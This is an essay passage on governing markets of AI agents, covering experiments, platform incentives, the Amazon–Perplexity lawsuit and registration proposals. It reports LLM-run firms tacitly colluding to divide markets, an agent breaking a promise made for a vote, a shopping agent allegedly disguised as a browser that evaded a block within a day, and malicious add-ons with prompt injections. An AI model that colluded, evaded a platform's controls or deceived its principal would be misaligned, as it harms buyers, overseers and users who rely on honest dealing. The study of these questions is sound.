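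Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write laws in a fishing simulation where each agent needed seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. A law was a short program that could cap catches, fine members, move money or expel somebody. The agents discussed each proposed law, saw a preview of its effects and voted on it. If it passed, the simulation carried it out every round.

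When fish were plentiful, groups with laws avoided starvation in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups without laws. The difference is promising, but it was one of six comparisons, and after a correction for that it could easily be due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it yielded only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, and one group in 40 survived without starvation. Agents often proposed to expel members, but bills whose preview named the member to be expelled passed only 1.6% of the time. In a controlled repeat of one vote that changed the presentation, 8% of voters approved an expulsion when the preview named who would go, and 55% approved when the expulsion would happen later, even though most of them mentioned the removal in their reasons.

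The agents facing removal had done nothing wrong, and many people would hesitate to vote them out too, so this reluctance may not stop clubs of agents from using expulsion, the penalty that holds human clubs together. Rehm also found that a note saying expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note saying the agent would not survive cut it by only 10. Agents this responsive to procedural rules might run a fair disciplinary process, though nobody seems to have tested whether they would expel a member who had cheated.

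In another version, the group started with 100 units in a common fund. Five agents needed 35 units a round and the shrunken lake yielded 28, so the fund could have covered the 7-unit shortfall for all 12 rounds. Only 11 of the 40 groups survived without starvation. The other 29 probably overfished, and the fund could not make up for that.

Agents in all these experiments had equal rights to fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that earlier designs either gave agents equal rights or imposed institutions from outside. Real markets have large and small members, and a rule works only if the large ones obey it.

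### Who pays for punishment?

Rehm's agents never had to enforce anything themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), enforcement cost the agents tokens. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to pay into a common pot, which grew by 60% and was then shared equally. They could join a group that allowed punishment or one that didn't. In the group that allowed it, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent.

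If all seven agents are in that group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. Six punishers who spend one token each take 18 tokens from it, more than it gained. Five punishers take only 15, slightly less than it gained. Punishment costs each agent only one token when all six take part, but each would rather keep its token.

In the human experiment on which this one is based, almost everyone ended up in the group with punishment, and people punished more often than they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, 18.7 tokens on average against 18.3, but it hardly ever punished, and GPT-4o never did. These two models cooperated because they were inclined to, which works only until a participant joins who isn't inclined to cooperate. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens. All these models are from 2024 or early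 2025.

Newer models seem less generous. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everybody does), they averaged 0.07 with nothing to encourage cooperation. The average rose to 0.59 when agents played the same partner repeatedly, but only to between 0.23 and 0.32 when partners changed each round and agents could see one another's records. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, whereas human traders usually treat newcomers worse than partners with a good record.

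Contracts did best, at 0.80. Each agent proposed one, the group voted, and the winning contract set payments between players. Such payments can make honesty more profitable than cheating. For example, two sellers might earn $2 each if both are honest and $1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns $3 and its victim nothing. If a contract makes the lone cheat pay the other seller $2, the cheat keeps $1 and the honest seller receives $2. Each seller then earns $2 by being honest and $1 by cheating, whatever the other does.

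These agents wrote their own rules and did well under them, even though their instructions told them to care only about their own points. Cooperation rose further when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models replaced less successful ones. But the experiment guaranteed that every payment went through, so the agents did not have to find someone to hold the money and decide who cheated, as they would outside the laboratory.

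### Loans, promises and bought votes

*AI Agent Economics* gave agents the means to form economic relations but did not instruct them to. Six agents spent 25 days in a world where they used up energy every day and dropped out when they had none left. They could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three puzzles a day. They could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader. In a separate world without puzzles, the agents talked and voted but gave each other nothing.

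Once there was scarce work, agents lent energy, helped others that were about to run out of it, and traded votes for jobs. The researchers counted 20 loans across 24 worlds, but only included those where energy came back within a day, so the figure doesn't show how often borrowers failed to repay.

The world had no mechanism for enforcing promises, and the agents' record of keeping them was mixed. Candidates made 54 promises of work and kept 15. Only two of the others counted as clear breaches, because a candidate who lost the election had no work to give. In one case, an agent promised another a job in return for its vote, won, and gave all three jobs to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

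The closest thing to a penalty was self-imposed, when leaders admitted a failure and stayed out of the next election, which happened 18 times. The study counted no fines or boycotts by other agents. Eight exchanges of votes for work went through, each benefiting the two parties and leaving someone else without a job. In these small worlds, agents readily made deals and did favours, but they produced little that a guest, a neighbour or a rival could rely on. The experimenters even had to supply the voting, the accounts and the checks on finished work.

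### Checking a market's own rules

Outsiders assessing whether a club enforces its rules can start with its disciplinary record. If the club has never fined or expelled anyone, its members may all comply, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program suggests that the club may not be punishing violations. If it has expelled a member, outsiders can check whether the same principal still trades in the market under another name or has moved to a rival market without losing much.

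It helps to ask who would object if the club dropped a particular rule. Guests would object to losing a rule against double booking, but only sellers would object to losing a minimum price. Baronchelli suggests asking whether a person harmed by the outcome can reach anyone with the authority to correct it. The neighbour of a noisy flat can't do so if the club hears complaints only from members.

Conventions have to be tested in whole groups of agents, because agents tested alone may show no sign of what a group will prefer. A tester can also add one agent that always insists on different terms. If the others soon adopt those terms, anyone willing to run such an agent can set the market's customs.

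## Will platforms and payment networks do the governing?

A platform's owner can remove a seller, freeze its money or change the rules without a vote, while a club has to persuade its members to punish one of their own. On this view, platforms and payment networks already govern agent trade. When Ben's agent books a room through a travel site and pays by card, the site has vetted the hotel and the card network can reverse the payment. A protocol, a shared set of technical rules, may also let the hotel confirm whose agent is booking.

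These companies can act within seconds, but whether they will depends on what they gain by it.

### What a platform gains by preventing fraud

Suppose a guest books two holiday flats a year through a site, at $200 each, and the site keeps 15%. It earns $60 a year from her. At a continuation weight of 0.8 from one year to the next, her future bookings are worth

60 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = $240

to the site. If a fake listing takes her $200 and she never returns, the site loses more than she does.

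But it loses the $240 only if she notices the fraud and leaves. If *q* is the probability that she does both, preventing the fraud saves the site an expected $240*q* in future fees. Allowing it earns the site $30 in commission, unless it has to refund it. If the site keeps the commission, it gains by preventing the fraud only when *q* is above one in eight, even if checking listings costs nothing. A guest may well leave if she has several good sites to choose from, but she may complain and stay if only one is worth using. Press coverage increases the site's losses from a fraud, since other guests may leave too.

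*q* is zero for the hotel manager who never learns that she bought an unnecessary pump. The neighbours of a noisy party pay the site no fees, so their lost sleep isn't part of the calculation, and harm to a rival site may even count as a gain.

### eBay's guarantee

eBay had strong reasons to protect its buyers, and it did so without waiting for a regulator. In 2010 it began to guarantee refunds for goods that did not arrive or did not match their description, and it recovered the money from sellers where it could. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied how the guarantee changed trade on the site. Sellers with eBay's badge for good service had been able to charge more than others, and this premium shrank because buyers had less to fear from sellers without one. Sellers' quality improved, and poor sellers left faster. Hui and colleagues estimate that the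 guarantee raised total welfare, meaning the combined gains of buyers and sellers, by 2.9%.

Two members of the team worked at eBay, so the result calls for some caution, but its direction makes sense. Like the deposits in Lei and colleagues' experiment, a refund removes the profit from the fraudulent sale itself, unless the seller has already withdrawn the money.

### When the platform is also a seller

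Platforms have less reason to be fair to the businesses they compete with. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record the search results that a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. Amazon's brands may be better in ways the data omit, so this doesn't prove that shoppers were worse off.

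In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) studied what happened when Amazon started selling products that outside sellers already offered on its site. Over ten months, Amazon began selling about 3% of the products they tracked, and it tended to choose successful ones. The affected sellers then became less likely to expand on Amazon. But demand for the products rose and delivery became cheaper, so buyers probably gained while competing sellers lost. This is consistent with Amazon looking after the people who can easily leave its platform.

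Advertising creates another conflict. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from it in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. That income depends on people seeing sponsored products as they browse, and an AI agent can skip those products. A platform could also supply its own shopping agent and steer purchases toward its own goods. Favouritism would be harder to detect there than in a list of search results, because the shopper might see only the final choice.

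### Reversing a payment

Card networks govern trade in a narrower way. If a hotel takes Ben's money and has no room for him, he can ask his bank for a chargeback. The bank takes the payment back from the hotel's bank, which takes it from the hotel. The hotel can contest the chargeback with evidence, and the card network's rules determine who wins. A business with too many disputes pays penalties and may lose the right to accept cards. Chargebacks give a small buyer a usable remedy against a business in another country, which courts seldom do.

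Chargebacks are partly the result of deliberate governance design. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50 and gives customers a right to dispute billing errors. The card networks added their own rules to these protections.

Payment dispute rules are better suited to an agent booking a room that doesn't exist than to one paying $247 for a room it could have found for $200, because in the second case the principal got what they ordered and there is nothing to reverse. Most blockchain payments are final unless someone adds a refund system. Even with one, the five-cent payments that programs now make to each other are too small to dispute individually, although a seller that cheated a million agents out of five cents each would make $50,000.

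### Identity, authority and liability in the protocols

The newer protocols are meant to give agents some of the identity and records that *An Economy of AI Agents* found missing. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Cloudflare began working with Visa and Mastercard on security protocols for automated shopping in October 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use cryptography to help shops distinguish legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. In Visa's version, the agent signs its requests with a secret key and the shop checks the signature against a matching public key, so an impostor can't pass the check just by copying the agent's name.

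A signature identifies an agent but doesn't show what its user allowed it to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed records of that permission, called mandates. If the user is present, they sign the exact purchase, including the price. If the agent will buy while they are away, they sign their conditions in advance, such as a hotel with a gym for under $200 a night.

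Under OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, from the same month, the shop remains the seller and is responsible for accepting or declining orders from ChatGPT and for handling delivery and returns. ChatGPT passes on a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, so an agent that goes wrong can't spend the money elsewhere.

Together these protocols would help a lot in a dispute. If Ana's signed conditions require a gym and her agent books a hotel without one, the record shows that the agent exceeded its authority. If she had asked only for "a nice room", the record would be of little use to her. But who has to pay still depends on contracts, card rules and law.

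The protocols also can't make an agent identify itself. An agent that will be turned away if it identifies itself has a good reason to pose as a human shopper, and Amazon says this happened in its store.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity agreed in late 2024 to keep its agents off Amazon but resumed using them there when it released Comet. In a letter to the company, Amazon (2025) claimed that Perplexity had disguised Comet as an ordinary Google Chrome browser and had refused to make it identify itself.

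Amazon then tried to block Perplexity's agent by technical means. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint dates the block to 19 August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. If that is accurate, one of the world's largest retailers kept the agent out for a day at most.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). While the case was pending, Amazon changed its agreement with sellers to require, from 4 March 2026, that software agents identify themselves and stop when Amazon told them to.

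On 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Comet's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. She found that Perplexity had probably broken the law by entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, even though the customers had given theirs. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the order never took effect because stays kept it on hold during the appeal.

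On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They therefore treated the shopper as the person who accessed Amazon.

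Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. The browser on the user's computer makes every request to Amazon. The judges therefore thought that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to accessing Amazon's site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent.

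Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What power to exclude agents remains

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists claims for breach of contract, interference with property and unfair competition among the remaining options. Platforms can also still detect and block agents by technical means.

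Platforms can use contracts to enforce rules even where hacking law does not apply. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying public LinkedIn profiles did not count as access without authorisation under the hacking law. But the lower court later found that hiQ, the company that copied them, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

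Amazon's position is more awkward because its Conditions of Use are an agreement with the shopper. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints about Muse are all about Meta, which isn't a party to that agreement. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who send agents, but it would lose their business, so by the earlier calculation it has good reason not to do this often.

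A site can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists which programs may visit. In September Amazon used its file to ask 99 named agents to stay off the entire site. Agents can ignore the file, and Muse was not on the list because Meta had not published a name for it. Meta's engineers wrote that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity.

Amazon nevertheless detected Muse and blocked it on 20 September. The next day it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*) notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. By 1 December, a judge had trimmed the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

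The August ruling may also protect some agents better than others. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, while Muse uses a browser on a separate virtual machine. If Meta's computers contact Amazon directly, a court might decide that Meta, rather than the shopper, has accessed the site. Ropes & Gray advise developers that such differences in design could change the outcome. The law would then favour agents that run on people's own devices, although where an agent runs has little to do with how honestly or safely it shops.

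### Security or advertising?

Amazon gives serious reasons for blocking Muse. It says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but this concerns its advertising interests more than security.

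The block alone can't show which motive matters more. One test is whether the platform admits a competitor's agent that meets its stated conditions. Amazon refuses GoogleAgent-Shopping by name on its list. An agent needs a known name to be listed this way, so identifying itself was evidently not enough to get in. Amazon does follow part of the standard it sets for others, since its own Buy for Me agent, which makes purchases on other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

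Competition between platforms gives shoppers some protection. In late 2025, Amazon and Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, both restricted shopping agents, and together they controlled more than half of American e-commerce. By the time Amazon shut Muse out, Shopify had confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its system. If enough people want to shop by agent, Amazon will have to weigh the sales it loses by blocking agents against the advertising revenue it would lose by allowing them. Both companies can make that choice without a regulator, but a small seller that depends on Amazon for most of its income has to accept Amazon's decision.

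### A registry that tightened its rules after abuse

Platforms can start with few rules and add them when something goes wrong. One example is ClawHub, a registry of add-ons, called "skills", for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could publish a skill.

In early February, researchers at Koi Security reported that they had checked all 2,857 skills and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. One campaign accounted for 335 of them. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and led users to install software that stole passwords. The requirement that accounts be at least a week old had hardly slowed the attackers.

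OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub began hiding any skill with more than three reports. About a week after Koi's findings, ClawHub also started scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and blocking those flagged as malicious.

This is a point in favour of private governance. Outside researchers found the problem and the registry acted within days, although no law had required it to check skills in advance. Steinberger had good reason to act quickly, since few people would keep using an agent whose add-ons stole from them.

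But the correction did not help people whose passwords had already been stolen. Correcting problems afterwards works best for reversible harms, such as a bad booking, and poorly for stolen secrets. The new controls also had a gap in that four accounts were enough to hide an honest competitor's skill, so one person could do it with fake accounts (a Sybil attack). Scanners recognise known malware well, but prompt injections written in plain language are harder to catch, and OpenClaw warned that scanning would not stop everything.

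### Disputes between platforms

Even if every platform governed its own agents well, someone would have to handle trades between platforms. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each tightly control their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He contrasts this with the view of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, that disorder required a single sovereign. Baronchelli would rather divide powers among institutions, as markets often do.

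Suppose Ben's agent runs on one platform and the hotel's agent on another. Ben cancels and asks for his money back. His platform recorded the booking as refundable, but the hotel's platform recorded it as non-refundable. Each company might side with its own customer. If Ben paid by card, the card network can settle the dispute. If he paid in one platform's own currency, only a court may be able to settle it.

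Amazon and Perplexity could take their dispute to court, but the case was still at an early stage a year after Amazon sued. A dispute over one hotel booking would not justify the expense of such a lawsuit. The delay also matters for the two companies, because Perplexity could keep sending its assistant to Amazon while the injunction was on hold.

Baronchelli's outcome isn't inevitable, because competitors sometimes set up a shared organisation to enforce common rules. Visa began as a card programme that one bank licensed to others. In 1970 the banks turned it into a company they owned jointly, which let them settle payments and disputes under the same rules. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because a card that worked only with one bank's merchants was much less useful. A company with a dominant shop and its own shopping agent may see less benefit in cooperating with other agents. A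 shared organisation can also become powerful itself, and American merchants have been suing Visa and Mastercard over card fees since 2005.

### Closed and open networks

How much these disputes matter will depend on whether agent networks are closed or open. In a closed network, one company supplies the agents and decides which businesses they can deal with, much as Apple decides which apps to allow in its App Store. In an open network, any agent can deal with any other, as any browser can visit almost any website.

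Closed networks make many forms of governance easier. The owner can check sellers before admitting them, keep all ratings in one place and insure customers against an agent's mistakes. But the owner can also charge high fees and sell the top spots in its recommendations. Someone who uses one network at work and another at home might need two agents that can't coordinate, and these could book two trips for the same weekend.

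An open network limits those abuses because people can leave. In the earlier calculation, easy switching raises *q*, so each company has more to lose by tolerating fraud. Competition may also push down fees. But an open network needs shared methods for finding agents, checking who they are and excluding bad ones. Many companies, and perhaps governments, have to agree on these methods, whereas the owner of a closed network can choose them alone.

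Being able to leave a platform easily also helps cheats, unless a seller's record follows its principal to the next one. A platform may be reluctant to share its records, since a seller with years of good ratings is much less likely to leave if it can't take those ratings with it.

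## Do designed rules do better than none?

A failing market can still be better off without the rule that officials would write for it. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized a "nirvana" approach to policy, which compares a real market with an ideal rule. It is more useful to compare the market with the rule that real officials would write, given their budget, their knowledge, and pressure from the firms it would bind.

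Suppose guests make 1,000 bookings a month in a market for holiday flats, and 30 of them are frauds costing $200 each, or $6,000 in total. A new law makes every host prove who they are. If it stops two thirds of the frauds, guests save $4,000. Checking documents costs $2,000, and some honest hosts who rarely rent out their flats leave the market, which loses trades worth $1,500. The law then produces a net gain of $500. If it stops only half of the frauds, the result is a net loss of $500, but the law will still look like a success to anyone who counts only frauds.

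Large firms may also welcome a law because it hurts their smaller rivals. If complying costs every firm $50,000 a year, that is 5 cents a sale for a firm with a million sales and $50 a sale for a firm with a thousand. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938. A licence for AI agents could also keep out new firms if the biggest platforms help write its conditions.

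Designers of agent markets also know little about the traders. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points out that every familiar economic institution developed among humans, who can't be copied. When someone copies an AI agent, the law could treat the copy as a new supplier, as extra capacity for the old one, or as an heir that shares the old one's duties. Gurney and Morstatter simulated all three. The agents did the same 64 tasks in the same way each time, but the rules changed who owned the copied skill, who owed the work and who was paid. The simulation doesn't show which rule works best, and human history offers little guidance.

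### Fines in a market of language models

The most direct experimental evidence for designed rules comes from *Institutional AI*. In its experiment, language models ran two firms that sold two products, and each round they chose how much of each product to make. The models were told to maximise long-run profit and could not message each other. The set-up copied an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the firms divided the market by each concentrating on one product.

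Lin and colleagues' figures show why firms would do this. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other makes, it makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

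Dividing the market is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm. A fine of *S* dollars that follows with probability *p* removes the temptation if

*pS* ≥ 356.

The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, which would be $630 here. That is enough if firms expect to pay it at least 57% of the time.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three regimes, 15 for each of six pairings of AI models. In three pairings, both firms ran on the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three they ran on different models. One regime had no rules. In another, each firm's written instructions banned collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions, but nobody enforced the ban.

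The last regime enforced its rules through a "governance graph", a public list of the standings a firm could have and the events that would move it from one to another. Each firm began in good standing. A program called the Oracle checked the public sales figures for four patterns:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar
- one firm dominating a product
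- a firm concentrating on one product

The Oracle used fixed thresholds rather than a language model's judgement. When a pattern crossed its threshold, a second program, the Controller, could impose only the penalties that the graph listed. It recorded each one in a log that allowed additions but no changes. Penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms that kept coordinating could be suspended from production for several rounds. A firm that improved for two rounds earned a credit towards a lower fine. Every round, each firm read a notice with its own standing, its rival's standing and advice on how to recover.

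The researchers graded each market by how much more concentrated it was than the competitive outcome. The complete division in the example would count as severe.

| Collusion | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions reduced the average grade in all six line-ups, although no market under any regime was free of signs of collusion. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. On a scale from 0 to 4, it lowered the average for pairs of Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT firms from 2.93 to 3.60. Karten and colleagues trained a model for market stability and found that training can change agents' behaviour more than instructions do. However, training affects only agents whose makers choose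 to do it.

The Controller had to impose sanctions as well as threaten them. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and only nine of the 90 markets went without any penalty. An institution like this needs someone who can fine firms repeatedly, and nobody has that power over agents that trade across several platforms.

The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. The notices told firms to spread their production across both products, and the grade measured how well they did so. The researchers did not use prices, which matter to buyers, as a main measure. Total profits were 16% lower with sanctions than with no rules, which suggests that buyers gained, but the fines account for part of that fall.

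It is also unclear how much the fines added to the effect of the notices, because in Yang and colleagues' experiment a short note changed sellers' behaviour but lost sales alone did not. Firms under the written prohibition got no such feedback, so a fairer test would give them the same notices without the fines.

The researchers tried several versions of the rules in the same kind of market, chose the best, and then ran fresh tests, an advantage regulators usually lack. Their market also had only two firms, neither of which could come back under a new name after a suspension. Because the Oracle judged results rather than intentions, a firm could look guilty because its rival had given up a product. Competition law mostly avoids this error by requiring evidence of an agreement, but this means it misses tacit collusion.

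### Rules that got in the way

A simulation described in Harvard Business Review (2026) gives a less favourable picture of designed rules. AI agents represented businesses looking for deals with one another. The researchers varied how much commercial information the firms disclosed, how much the agents could decide alone, whether they could see reputations, and how rigid a procedure they had to follow.

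Disclosure was the only measure that helped consistently. Visible reputations mainly helped agents decide whom to deal with, and made them more likely to propose a first meeting. Greater autonomy helped most later, when agents had to move from assessing a deal to committing to it. Agents who had to follow the structured procedure made less progress in the early and middle stages.

The results may differ from those of *Institutional AI* because its governance graph let firms produce whatever they liked and penalised certain results, while a rigid procedure limits how agents can bargain. The two studies also measured different things. The Harvard Business Review researchers measured progress towards a deal, so they would have counted a procedure that stopped bad deals as a failure. *Institutional AI* looked for signs of collusion, so it would have missed rules that made honest trade harder.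 The Harvard Business Review researchers still conclude that trade between agents needs deliberate governance, so they are arguing against only one kind of rule.

Even disclosure can do harm. Extra information can't hurt someone who decides alone, because they can ignore it, but *Who Should Know What?* (2026) points out that in a negotiation it may also change what the other side demands. Suppose a hotel would accept $100 for a room and Ben would pay up to $150. If the hotel's agent learns Ben's limit, it may insist on $145. If Ben has told his agent to save him at least $20, there is no deal, and he and the hotel lose the $50 gain they could have shared. A law that makes hotels reveal a building site next door is therefore safer than one that makes guests reveal their budgets.

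Payment rules can have side effects too. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 AI agents hired one another for work such as coding and data analysis. The buyer inspected the work before deciding what to pay, but had to pay at least half the agreed price. The minimum protects workers from buyers who take good work and pay nothing.

The guaranteed minimum payment also protects bad workers. Suppose a job pays $10 and costs $4 to do properly, while useless work costs nothing. Buyers pay the full price for good work with probability *p*, and otherwise pay the minimum, which is $0 without the guarantee and $5 with it. They always pay the minimum for useless work. Without the guarantee, good work earns an average of 10*p* − 4 after costs and useless work earns nothing, so good work is more profitable if *p* is above 0.4. With the guarantee, good work earns 1 + 5*p* and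 useless work earns $5, so *p* has to be above 0.8.

The example leaves out reputation, which workers in Diagon could lose. But Liu and colleagues did find persistent friction over payment alongside gains from trade. They report that changing one rule could have unintended effects on behaviour and welfare across the market, and they warn that rules become harder to change once software and trading records depend on them.

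### What disclosure laws did for shareholders

Securities law provides a longer record of designed rules in human markets. The US Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new shares to the public to register them and publish details about the business. Stigler tested its effect in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) by comparing shares issued between 1923 and 1928 with shares issued between 1949 and 1955. In both periods, the new shares trailed the wider market by almost a fifth after a year. He concluded that the law had no important effect on the quality of new shares.

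The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. After the first year, shares issued in the later period held up better than those issued in the earlier one, and the economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman soon disputed Stigler's data and his reading of them. The American economy also changed too much between the 1920s and the 1950s for a comparison of the two periods to isolate the effect of one law. Returns on new shares varied less in the later period, but that could mean the law kept out either frauds or honest but risky new companies.

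*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) has a better comparison. Companies listed on stock exchanges had been required to publish regular accounts since 1934, but companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of an exchange, had not. In 1964 Congress extended the requirement to the larger over-the-counter companies, at first those with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. Listed companies already followed the rules, so their share prices show how over-the-counter shares would have moved without the change.

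Shares in the companies most affected by the disclosure law gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than comparable listed shares from when the law was proposed until it took effect. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. If disclosure had brought only paperwork, these prices should have fallen.

Part of the gain may have come at the expense of the companies' own insiders. A manager who had been buying from his brother's firm at inflated prices might have had to stop once shareholders could see it, and the shareholders would have gained what he lost. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how large this part was. Still, the companies could have published the same accounts voluntarily before 1964, and those most affected by the law had not done so. This is good evidence that a designed rule can add something private governance had left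 out.

Requiring companies to disclose their accounts suited the stock market because courts and a regulator could punish companies that lied, and professional investors read the accounts. Requiring owners to publish their agents' instructions would be less useful if nobody could check that the agents ran on those instructions.

### Registration, bonds and insurance

Several proposals try to fix particular failures of agent markets. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-level register to address sellers who escape a bad record by changing names and agents that can lose more money than their owners have. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a defined legal form, with protections such as limited liability to encourage owners to sign up. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for people the agent harms, and a contract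 that sets out how to resolve disputes.

The company with $500 in the bank has an agent that can make deals worth $50,000. If a $50,000 bond costs 2% a year, the company would have to pay $1,000, twice what it has. It would have to raise more money or restrict its agent to smaller deals. That is good for anyone the agent might harm, but the same fee would keep out an honest newcomer with little money.

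Courts and the firms that issue the bonds would enforce the scheme. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need, and the resulting insurance market to keep the scheme going without a government mandate. This is optimistic, because owners with the most to hide have the least reason to register. The scheme could work if shops and banks refused to deal with unregistered agents. Rewarding owners with limited liability is also risky, because it gives them the same reason to gamble as the lender in the earlier example, unless the bond is big enough to cover the losses.

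A register also reduces people's privacy somewhat, since it could reveal everything a person's agents buy. AI Frontiers suggests that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through legal process after an agent had caused harm. It also suggests that industry could begin with existing standards, without a new law or government body. Somebody must still refuse people a second identity, as with Friedman and Resnick's free identity.

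Insurers may be quicker than governments to demand safe behaviour. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) notes that cyber insurers made multi-factor login a condition of cover, and companies adopted it to stay insured. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, already uses independent audits. But insurers worry about harms their customers would have to pay for. If the law doesn't make the owner of a pricing agent liable for tacit collusion, no insurer will ask whether the agent colludes.

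Somebody also has to act on what an audit finds. Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings in 1995 with hidden trading losses of about £827 million. He also ran the office that recorded his trades. Observer notes that internal auditors had pointed out this weakness the year before, and that managers were slow to respond. Agent markets should likewise prevent any agent from altering the only reliable record of what it did.

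### A duty of loyalty

Registration doesn't help a principal whose own assistant works against him. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses this problem using the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human estate agent has to be loyal to the client, stay within the authority the client gave and pass on important information. By that standard, an assistant that steers Ben to hotels paying it a commission is disloyal, even if he never notices.

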